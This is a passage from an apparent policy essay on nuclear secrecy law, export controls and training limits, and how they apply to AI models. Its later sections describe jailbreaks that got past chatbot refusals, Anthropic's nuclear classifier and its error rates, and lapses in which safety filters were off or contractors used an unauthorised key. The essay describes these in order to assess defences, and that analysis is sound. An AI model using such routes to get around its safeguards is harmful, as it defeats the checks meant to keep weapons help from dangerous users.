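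Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's information to coordinate their research, to check their results, and as a goal, not simply as a blueprint. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. If so, a detailed description of a working bomb shortened the project from five or six years to four.

American policy became more open in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the nuclear industry under a single federal regulator, an arrangement that de La Bruyère (2025) recommends as a model for AI. The Act also relaxed the test for releasing information, from whether publication would harm the country's defence and security to whether it posed an "undue risk". At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists from more than 70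 countries exchanged previously secret research on reactors.

This openness probably helped some weapons programmes, but it is hard to say how much. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had received equipment and training as well as published papers, so declassification was not solely responsible. The United States continued to protect information about weapons design and enrichment. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, still presumes that most information about civilian reactors is public and that details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret.

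### The Progressive case

Only one court has ruled directly on the born secret rule. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, used published sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for The Progressive, a left-wing magazine. The article was meant to show that secrecy stifled debate more than it protected anyone. The department saw a draft and asked the magazine to cut parts of it, but the magazine refused.

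The government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, it called such data "classified at birth" and said it made no difference if Morland had worked some of it out independently. The government accepted that much of the science was public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain ideas together before. It also claimed that publication would do the country irreparable harm.

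On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. The Progressive accepted that press freedom has limits but argued that the article threatened no "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm". That wording was close to a standard that two Supreme Court justices had set out in 1971, when the court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, granted the government a preliminary injunction that barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Warren did so because the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends, though he did not think it would let an amateur build one. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

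The injunction prompted other people to show how much was already public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he responded with a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

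Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. Another Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September. Because the secret was now public, the government dropped the case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

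The injunction delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. There is no public evidence that the article later helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that had used it would be very unlikely to disclose it.

The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never considered the rule. Criminal cases haven't settled the question either. Mark and Scher note that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a public trial can confirm the secret or reveal others.

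### The Iraqi documents

In 2006 the US government published nuclear information that its own experts thought it should have kept secret. That March it had set up a website for documents captured in Iraq at the urging of congressional Republicans, who said public access to material from 48,000 boxes would help people understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed (Broad, 2006, *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*).

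From September 2006, a US government website posted roughly a dozen documents about Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Officials had reviewed and cleared them first. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained in October, and the government quickly removed two. Diplomats told The New York Times that IAEA officials had also protested, because they feared that the documents could help a state such as Iran. The government closed the whole site on 2 November, after the newspaper asked about it. WVIA's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006) mentions reports that some of the material went beyond what was easily available online.

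The documents had been online for weeks, and nobody outside the government knows who copied them. They may have added little to what Iran already knew from its own weapons research and papers from the Khan network. But the episode showed that secrecy depended on reviewers recognising a few dangerous pages among millions, most of them in Arabic, under political pressure to publish quickly.

### Did secrecy buy useful time?

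Wellerstein thinks secrecy has done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Factors such as cost, politics, treaties and sabotage have usually determined whether states succeeded, and information that people can write down rarely has. This fits the case of Libya, which bought drawings it couldn't use.

Secrecy has also weakened public debate about nuclear weapons in the United States. Most Americans never knew how large their country's arsenal had become. It peaked at more than 30,000 warheads in the 1960s. Wellerstein argues that people, including scholars, came to think of nuclear policy as too secret to discuss even when the facts were available. A small group therefore made decisions that affected hundreds of millions of people.

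Defenders of secrecy can reply that it slows programmes down even if it doesn't stop them, and that any delay gives diplomats more time. Wellerstein calls this a reasonable argument that is hard to prove. The historical record is too crude to settle it. Hymans counts only seventeen determined attempts to build nuclear weapons, and the successful ones took anywhere from a few years to several decades. If secrecy added a year to every programme, the delay would be undetectable in those figures, although it could matter a great deal to a country trying to prevent a particular bomb.

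Both sides may be right about different secrets. It makes little sense to hide facts that a competent physicist can work out, or that anyone can find in a library, as the Argonne physicists showed. Test results and the details of advanced warheads are much harder to reconstruct. Wellerstein imagines that a reasonable person would accept secrecy about a fact that would show a North Korean scientist how to make weapons more powerful with less material. The government could not give that explanation in public without revealing the fact.

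Officials also have good reasons to keep each minor secret. Releasing a single obscure fact will rarely improve public debate, and they can always imagine a hostile government using it. After decades of such decisions, the collection of secrets is enormous, and even the people who manage it can't always tell which ones are already on Wikipedia.

Language models make secrecy a little less useful for protecting anything that people can work out from public sources. Many facts were public but hard to find, which gave some protection. A model can now find and combine them in minutes.

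### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The definition of Restricted Data depends on what the information is about, and the author doesn't matter. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets officials classify a combination of facts that are individually public, and a leak does not automatically make a secret public in law. Applied to a language model, the rules suggest roughly the following:

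| What the model writes | Would it be Restricted Data? |
|---|---|
| Textbook physics | Almost certainly not, since the rules presume that basic science is public |
| A nuclear secret that somebody leaked online | Yes, unless officials have declassified it |
| Public facts in a revealing new combination | Possibly, as in Morland's case |
| A new result about weapons design | Probably, even if the model calculated it without any secret source |

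No court has applied the rules to a language model. The rules are also narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce publicly that it has done so. Officials must consider whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility, and they can't classify it if they have significant doubt about the need. This procedure suits a single company's invention but would be unworkable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

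Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the law may also cover the model itself. They suggest that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, its weights might be classified as soon as training puts the information in them. If a company runs the model on its own servers, filters can block the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

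The regulations give this argument some support. They define classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. They also require people who want to publish material that may contain Restricted Data to have the Energy Department review it first. Read literally, these rules could apply to the release of an open-weight model.

Reviewers can't read a model's weights as they would read an article, so they would have to question the model, and it might answer ten thousand questions safely and then reveal something secret in its next answer. The theory that secrecy law already covers models is also hard to apply to models that reason well. If a model counts as secret because it could work out a weapon design, then a talented physicist's brain should count as secret too. A court might answer that a model can be copied and published while a physicist's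 brain can't, but that difference is more a reason for Congress to write a new rule than evidence that the old one already applies.

### Who would be liable?

A model can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to charge a person or a company. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, people who disclose restricted data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose, the maximum is ten years.

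A user who got a weapon design from a model and sent it to a foreign government would be the easiest to convict. A developer would be much harder to convict, because it doesn't intend to send weapon designs to foreign governments and doesn't know what each user will ask. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors might still succeed. Judge Warren seemed to assume that The Progressive had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article was dangerous. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models could help people make weapons, and prosecutors could quote those warnings.

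That argument seems weak against a company that has tested its model and tried to block dangerous answers. A general warning about weapons doesn't show that the company expected a particular secret to reach a particular country. Warren's ruling was also a preliminary decision in a civil case, and a criminal court would apply a stricter standard of proof. The argument is stronger against a developer that learned of a specific problem and released the weights anyway.

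The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* creates a separate offence for officials, contractors and their employees who knowingly give Restricted Data to someone without authorisation, even if they do not intend to harm the country. Several leading AI developers have federal contracts, so this may be a problem for them. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answer would count as a company "knowingly" communicating something.

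A developer may also have difficulty finding out whether it has broken the law. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that information in public writing is secret or correct, because that would help anyone looking for it. A company without access to classified test data may therefore be unable to tell a harmless guess from a secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and create a review process that smaller developers can use too. That would help, but a precise public threshold could itself reveal what is secret.

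### Free speech and model releases

The US First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to orders that stop someone from publishing. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model much as they protect other writing. They think courts will also protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are billions of numbers that control a machine and that people can't read as ideas. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also examines whether the First Amendment protects weights.

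The distinction comes partly from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court treated human-readable source code as speech but later withdrew its opinion. In 2008 a court in Arizona refused to dismiss illegal export charges against an engineer who had taken nuclear plant software to Iran and who argued that code is speech. Courts seem willing to restrict software because of what it does, even if it also expresses something.

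Mark and Scher describe two ways the government could restrict AI. It could declare AI research secret, as it did with nuclear research, but courts would probably demand proof of direct and immediate harm before stopping publication. It could instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They think an approval requirement is easier to defend if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, developers can appeal to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Congress would have to pass a new law for either option.

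*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) has been cited as evidence that courts might accept limits based on future danger. The Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned help given directly to a particular group, while a developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, which is closer to publishing a book. The ruling would fit better if a company knowingly trained a model for a foreign weapons laboratory.

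In 2026 the US government restrained the release of an AI model without using secrecy law or any other law. The White House made a request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that, in August, a voluntary federal review of new models did not yet include open-weight ones.

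The born secret rule could give the government a stronger legal tool for nuclear information, but the government would have to use it before a model is released. The law firm Paul, Weiss said in June that legal action against a model already in circulation may fail, particularly if the model is open. The government dropped the Progressive case after one newspaper printed the secret. People can download thousands of copies of an open-weight model within a day, and an American court can't order a laboratory in North Korea to delete its copy. The court would have just as little power over a Chinese developer that published the weights.

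## How well have controls on teaching, travel and technology transfer worked?

Secrecy laws cover a fairly small body of classified knowledge. Governments use export and training rules to control much more knowledge that isn't secret, such as the skills of an experienced centrifuge engineer. Export lawyers use the term "intangible transfer" for know-how leaving a country through teaching, conversation, email or download. Rules on such transfers matter because successful nuclear programmes have mostly relied on their own citizens, many of whom trained abroad.

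### Rules on nuclear help and technology

Part 810 of the US energy regulations covers Americans who help with nuclear work abroad, even indirectly. The regulation's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines assistance to include instruction, training and "working knowledge", so an American engineer can break the rule without handing over any documents.

According to the Department of Energy's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, an American company may give reactor designs to a French one under a standing authorisation. Sharing technology for enriching uranium, or for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, requires specific permission from the Energy Secretary, whatever the destination. Public information is exempt, so a speaker may give a foreign customer a seminar based on published material. But the department warns that an unpublished analysis of public information may still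 need permission.

The Commerce Department has similar rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. If an American university shows controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the student's home country, called a "deemed export". Neither department counts US citizens, permanent residents or refugees as foreign. For people with several nationalities, Commerce looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while Energy considers all of them. An Iranian engineer who became a French citizen might therefore need more clearance for reactor work than for other technology.

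The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates nuclear export rules among 48 governments, including the United States, Russia and China. Members agree to control the technology for listed nuclear equipment, including drawings and training, but they exempt public information and basic scientific research. The group's guidelines are not a treaty, and each member enforces them through its own laws. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members.

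Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 soon after the Khan network's exposure, binds every UN member. Governments must keep weapons of mass destruction, and the technology for making them, away from terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors. The resolution requires Pakistan to stop another Khan from selling centrifuge plans privately. It does much less to stop a government from sharing its knowledge with another government as official policy.

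### UN limits on teaching Iranians and North Koreans

In 2006 the Security Council called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. That request ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran and returned in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany restored the earlier UN sanctions. Russia and China say the sanctions did not lawfully return, so their universities are unlikely to follow the request. Even governments that accept it have considerable freedom in how they carry it out.

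The limits on North Koreans are stricter. Since 2016 the council has required states to prevent specialised teaching that could help North Korea's weapons programmes, in subjects including advanced physics, nuclear engineering and advanced computer simulation. Later that year it told states to suspend most scientific cooperation with people whom the country officially sponsors.

These rules are still in force, but the UN no longer has independent experts checking whether states follow them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. It had investigated universities as well as ships and banks. In 2016, for example, it reported that a space science centre in India had trained about thirty North Koreans over two decades. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, now publish their own reports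 on sanctions violations without a UN mandate.

In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty promising scientific cooperation in fields including space, peaceful nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Russia probably cannot keep that promise fully without breaking the UN rules it voted for.

Even before the panel closed, North Korean scientists worked with foreigners fairly openly. Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy, of the James Martin Center, examined about 1,300 scientific articles that North Koreans wrote with foreign colleagues up to 2018. They judged that at least 100 had some identifiable significance for weapons of mass destruction, other military purposes or technology with military uses. Most of the foreign co-authors were in China. The study shows that the teaching limits left a lot of contact in place, though it doesn't show that any article helped a weapons programme.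 Scientists doing secret work would be unlikely to publish it.

### Vetting students

Since 2007 Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) has required many foreign postgraduates to get individual clearance from the Foreign Office before studying sensitive subjects. The government extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt.

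According to The Guardian, ATAS refused 13 Chinese students in 2016 and 1,104 Chinese students and researchers in 2022. The increase is weak evidence of how many were dangerous, because between those years the government extended the scheme to researchers and to military technologies unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, and became more suspicious of China.

Even a careful official can't predict a student's career. Rihab Taha, who became a leading figure in Iraq's biological weapons programme, earned a doctorate on plant disease at the University of East Anglia in the 1980s. Neither she nor her subject would necessarily have looked alarming at the time. Much of what weapons scientists learn at university is ordinary science, so blocking all of it would exclude thousands of harmless students for every future weapons scientist.

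In 2008 the Netherlands instead imposed a blanket ban on Iranian nationals in certain master's courses and nuclear sites, citing the UN resolution. A court in The Hague found this discriminatory in 2010, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in 2012. The government had not adequately justified excluding people for their nationality when the resolution allowed other methods. It could still vet Iranians, but it could no longer use the blanket ban, which had been easy to administer.

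Rejecting a student also prevents less than it used to, because the student can read the same papers at home and have a language model explain them. The student still loses access to a laboratory and to colleagues who would have pointed out mistakes. If tacit knowledge is as important as the history suggests, vetting remains useful for experimental subjects but is probably losing much of its value for theoretical ones.

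### Paying weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments tried to make weapons scientists less willing to leave. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding civilian research by former weapons scientists in 1994. A similar centre opened in Kyiv, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programmes.

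The fear that weapons experts would go to work abroad was reasonable, though there was no mass exodus. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. One such person could help a weapons programme more than many documents could.

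Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to measure whether Western grants had helped. About one in five said they would consider working in Iran, North Korea, Syria or Iraq for a year. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, while Russian grants made no such difference.

This is some of the best evidence that any control on know-how has worked, but it isn't conclusive. Ball and Gerber didn't assign the grants at random, and scientists who were good at winning Western grants may also have had better prospects at home or more sympathy for the West. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Pyongyang might also never have moved there. They had reasons to shade their answers too, since grant holders might want to seem loyal and those without grants might want to seem worth paying, but it isn't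 obvious which way this would bias the results.

The programmes also funded the wrong people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 97 projects in one Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

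Nobody has run a similar programme on that scale for scientists in Iran or North Korea, and neither government would be likely to allow one. The programmes for former Soviet scientists were run in cooperation with states that wanted the help.

### Does civilian nuclear training lead to weapons?

Some political scientists think the civilian nuclear help that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members has spread the ability to build weapons.

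In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as industrial capacity and military threats, he found that countries that received more civilian help were later more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced threats. Fuhrmann argues that training and equipment make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, so leaders who feel threatened are more tempted to try.

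Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found something similar for the IAEA itself, whose technical cooperation programme gives members training, equipment and expert advice, much of it for medicine and farming. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they compared records of this help with countries' weapons programmes. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining, enriching and reprocessing nuclear material, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

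A country that privately wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian nuclear training, so training and weapons programmes could be correlated even if training had no effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries privately want a bomb, and 15 of those 20 accept training, as do 15 of the other 80. Suppose also that one in five of the countries that want a bomb starts a weapons programme, whether or not it was trained, and that none of the others do. Three of the 30 trained countries (10%) would then start a programme, compared with one of the 70 untrained countries (1.4%), which would make trained countries seven times as likely to start one.

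Fuhrmann tried to allow for this problem, but statistics can only partly correct for leaders' secret intentions. South Africa supports his argument, because the United States trained South African nuclear scientists well before their government decided to build weapons.

Other scholars think the measure is too broad. In an exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010, Matthew Kroenig argued that the real danger lay in sensitive help, such as help with building an enrichment plant. A signed agreement might lead to a great deal of training or to none. Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes make a country more capable of building weapons, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

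All these studies are limited by how few countries have ever tried to build a nuclear weapon. Mark Bell (2016) tested dozens of proposed causes of nuclear proliferation and found that most did little to predict cases he had not used to fit the statistical model. With so few programmes, changing one country's starting date or dropping one country from the data can change a result.

On balance, the evidence supports strict limits on teaching enrichment and reprocessing. It is too weak to show that general nuclear training spreads weapons, and such training also keeps a country's scientists in contact with foreigners who might notice something wrong.

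### Why success is hard to measure

Failures of controls on know-how are usually better known than successes. Khan is well known for learning about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands, but nobody can name a student who would have joined a weapons programme if he hadn't been refused a university place. There may have been no such student, and if there was, he might have studied the same subject in another country, or his government might have assigned someone else. Intangible transfers also leave no customs records, so officials can't estimate how many they miss.

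It is just as easy to give the controls too much credit. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since governments introduced them, but this would probably be true even if the controls had done nothing, because few countries were trying and the programmes of that period also suffered from bad management and foreign bombing.

Governments could learn more by comparing the careers of people who were narrowly refused with those of people who were narrowly approved, since the two groups should otherwise be quite similar. They might need to follow thousands of scientists for decades to see any difference in weapons work, because so few people go into it.

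### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

Besides goods, export rules cover technical assistance for weapons and for technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2024, Stewart raised the possibility that a chatbot's help to a foreign engineer might therefore count as an export.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case that these agencies should attend to what models produce. The legal definitions depend on what information is for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute put simple questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one military category that an export specialist thought the State Department's rules probably controlled. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the answers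 were correct, so the test is better evidence of a legal risk than of a military one.

If such an answer is an export, the exporter is most plausibly the company running the model, since it decides who gets access and the foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so the company could face them even if it meant no harm. It would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked the model into answering.

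The exemption for public information covers much of what chatbots write, but probably not all. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one person isn't a publication. The Department of Energy's warning about unpublished analysis of public information suggests that the exemption doesn't cover all nuclear help either.

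That reasoning is convincing when a model works on a user's own problem. If an engineer uploads test data from a faulty machine and the model diagnoses the fault, the result is much closer to private consulting than to published information. The reasoning is less convincing for a general question, because anyone in the world could ask it and get roughly the same answer. No court has ruled on this distinction, and the government is not known to have applied Part 810 to a chatbot.

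Compliance would be very hard for chatbot developers in any case. A nuclear exporter normally knows its customer and has time to ask a lawyer. Small firms needed up to 40 hours of legal help for their first application, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), a rule that made it easier to export nuclear technology to the Philippines and Singapore. A chatbot answers in seconds, often with no information about the user's nationality, and users can lie if asked for it.

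UN limits on teaching fit chatbots even less well. A model that tutors a North Korean physicist does much of what the Security Council wanted to prevent. But the council wrote the limits for universities and human teachers, and a government can't screen a chatbot's users when it doesn't know who they are.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to whole models instead of particular answers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

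The government was worried about hacking, not about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic said the workaround was narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models could do. But the Commerce Department used a kind of letter it has often sent to companies whose exports might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such letters usually concern particular customers, mostly in China, but this one applied to all foreigners.

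It is doubtful whether export control law covers remote access to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bill would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such access.

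The government's best reply is that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

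A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would start to return on 1 July.

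The order took effect within hours, much faster than student vetting or a UN resolution. But it cut off hundreds of millions of people to reach a few Iranian and North Korean weapons scientists. Those scientists could have switched to another company's model the same evening, or might never have used Anthropic's.

### Who exports a downloaded model?

US export rules generally don't apply to software or technology published for anyone to use and pass on. A developer that posts an open-weight model on a public website may therefore not be exporting it in the legal sense, even if someone in Iran downloads it.

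| What the foreign user gets | Who might be the exporter | Do US export rules seem to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy of unpublished weights | The company that sends it | They could, if the government classes the weights as controlled technology |
| Use of a model on a company's servers | The company that runs it | Disputed since the order of June 2026 |
| A particular answer from that model | The company that runs it | Possibly, if the answer is controlled and not public |
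| Weights that anyone can download | Perhaps the developer that posted them | Probably not, because they are published |
| An answer from a downloaded model on the user's own computer | Nobody | No, because nothing crosses a border |

The last row matters most for a state. A nuclear engineer in Iran gets much the same help from a downloaded model as from a foreign consultant, but the conversation stays inside the building. An American consultant would need permission under Part 810 and might go to prison for helping without it, but the law has no equivalent person to punish when the help comes from a downloaded model.

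The government once planned to control weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of very large models, but only those whose developers keep the weights private, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule would not have covered models with published weights, which a foreign weapons laboratory could get most easily. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

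Congress could end the exemption for published weights, but it would have to deal with the free speech objections. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include speech protections even if weights turn out not to be speech. A new law could stop an American developer from posting its next model, but like the secrecy rules, it could do little about copies already online or about Chinese developers, who publish several of the best open-weight models.

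In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that would rent large amounts of computing power to companies from listed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Weapons of mass destruction are one of the rule's stated reasons. The rule could make it harder for Iran to train a powerful model of its own, but it would do little about a laboratory that runs a downloaded model on a few servers.

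## Which safeguards on models could stop a state?

Most safeguards work only while a model runs on its developer's servers. Once a state has its own copy, the developer can no longer refuse its requests, read its conversations or close its account. A government that wants a model's help with weapons could use a company's service under a false identity, download an open-weight model, or try to steal a stronger one. It only has to defeat the safeguards on the easiest of these routes.

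### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who ask openly and give up quickly, but persistent users can often find a way (a "jailbreak") to get around refusals. The US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of all four popular chatbots it tested, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026).

Classifiers provide a second check. They are separate from the model, so a user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past a classifier, which can block the conversation or alert the company's staff.

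Anthropic aims these protections mainly at attackers weaker than a state. For known chemical and biological weapons, it wants developers to show that their models don't make individuals and relatively small teams much more dangerous. For new weapons, it recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. It recommends this standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to it alone. On its own, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses.

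Existing safeguards would probably not stop a capable government team. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Anthropic's August risk report, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods. A foreign weapons programme would not report the jailbreaks it found to Anthropic, as the institute does.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with NNSA to develop the only classifier known to have been built with a nuclear weapons agency. After red-teaming Claude for a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let it share the contents, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

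Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations with NNSA. Anthropic therefore used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results to check, then refined the classifier and repeated the process. The tests used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

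The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 / 5.2 is about 73%. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones.

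Weapons work would make up a much smaller share of real conversations than it did of the test. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them concern weapons work. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The test can't rule out a 1% false alarm rate, because a classifier with that rate would still produce no false alarms on the test's 81 benign prompts about 44% of the time.

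Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately sending concerning prompts and didn't know it was running.

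The testers' prompts, like the artificial ones, were fairly clear examples. A classifier that catches 95% of such conversations would be very effective against a team that needed hundreds of them, since even one flag can lead to an investigation. But a weapons engineer's questions about a faulty pump or simulation software might never match an indicator, and the published detection rate doesn't apply to requests like that.

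In a WIRED article by Matthew Gault (2025), Heidy Khlaaf first made the more basic objection that a model never trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for future risks. That is reasonable, since models are improving quickly and a classifier is easier to build before anyone urgently needs it. But Khlaaf is right that no public evidence shows the classifier has prevented anything.

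Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. That would make the classifier more useful, because a user banned by one company can usually move to another, as the operator of the platform for life scientists did.

### Eleven months without filters

A safeguard also has to be switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have blocked.

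Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although the search could have missed misuse that didn't look dangerous.

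Outside vendors had hired and vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got such a job. North Korean workers already get remote technology jobs under false names, though there is no public sign that any of them got one of these.

In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access the day it found out. The company thinks that finding the larger gap makes it more likely that similar problems exist that it hasn't found.

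### Country limits and identity checks

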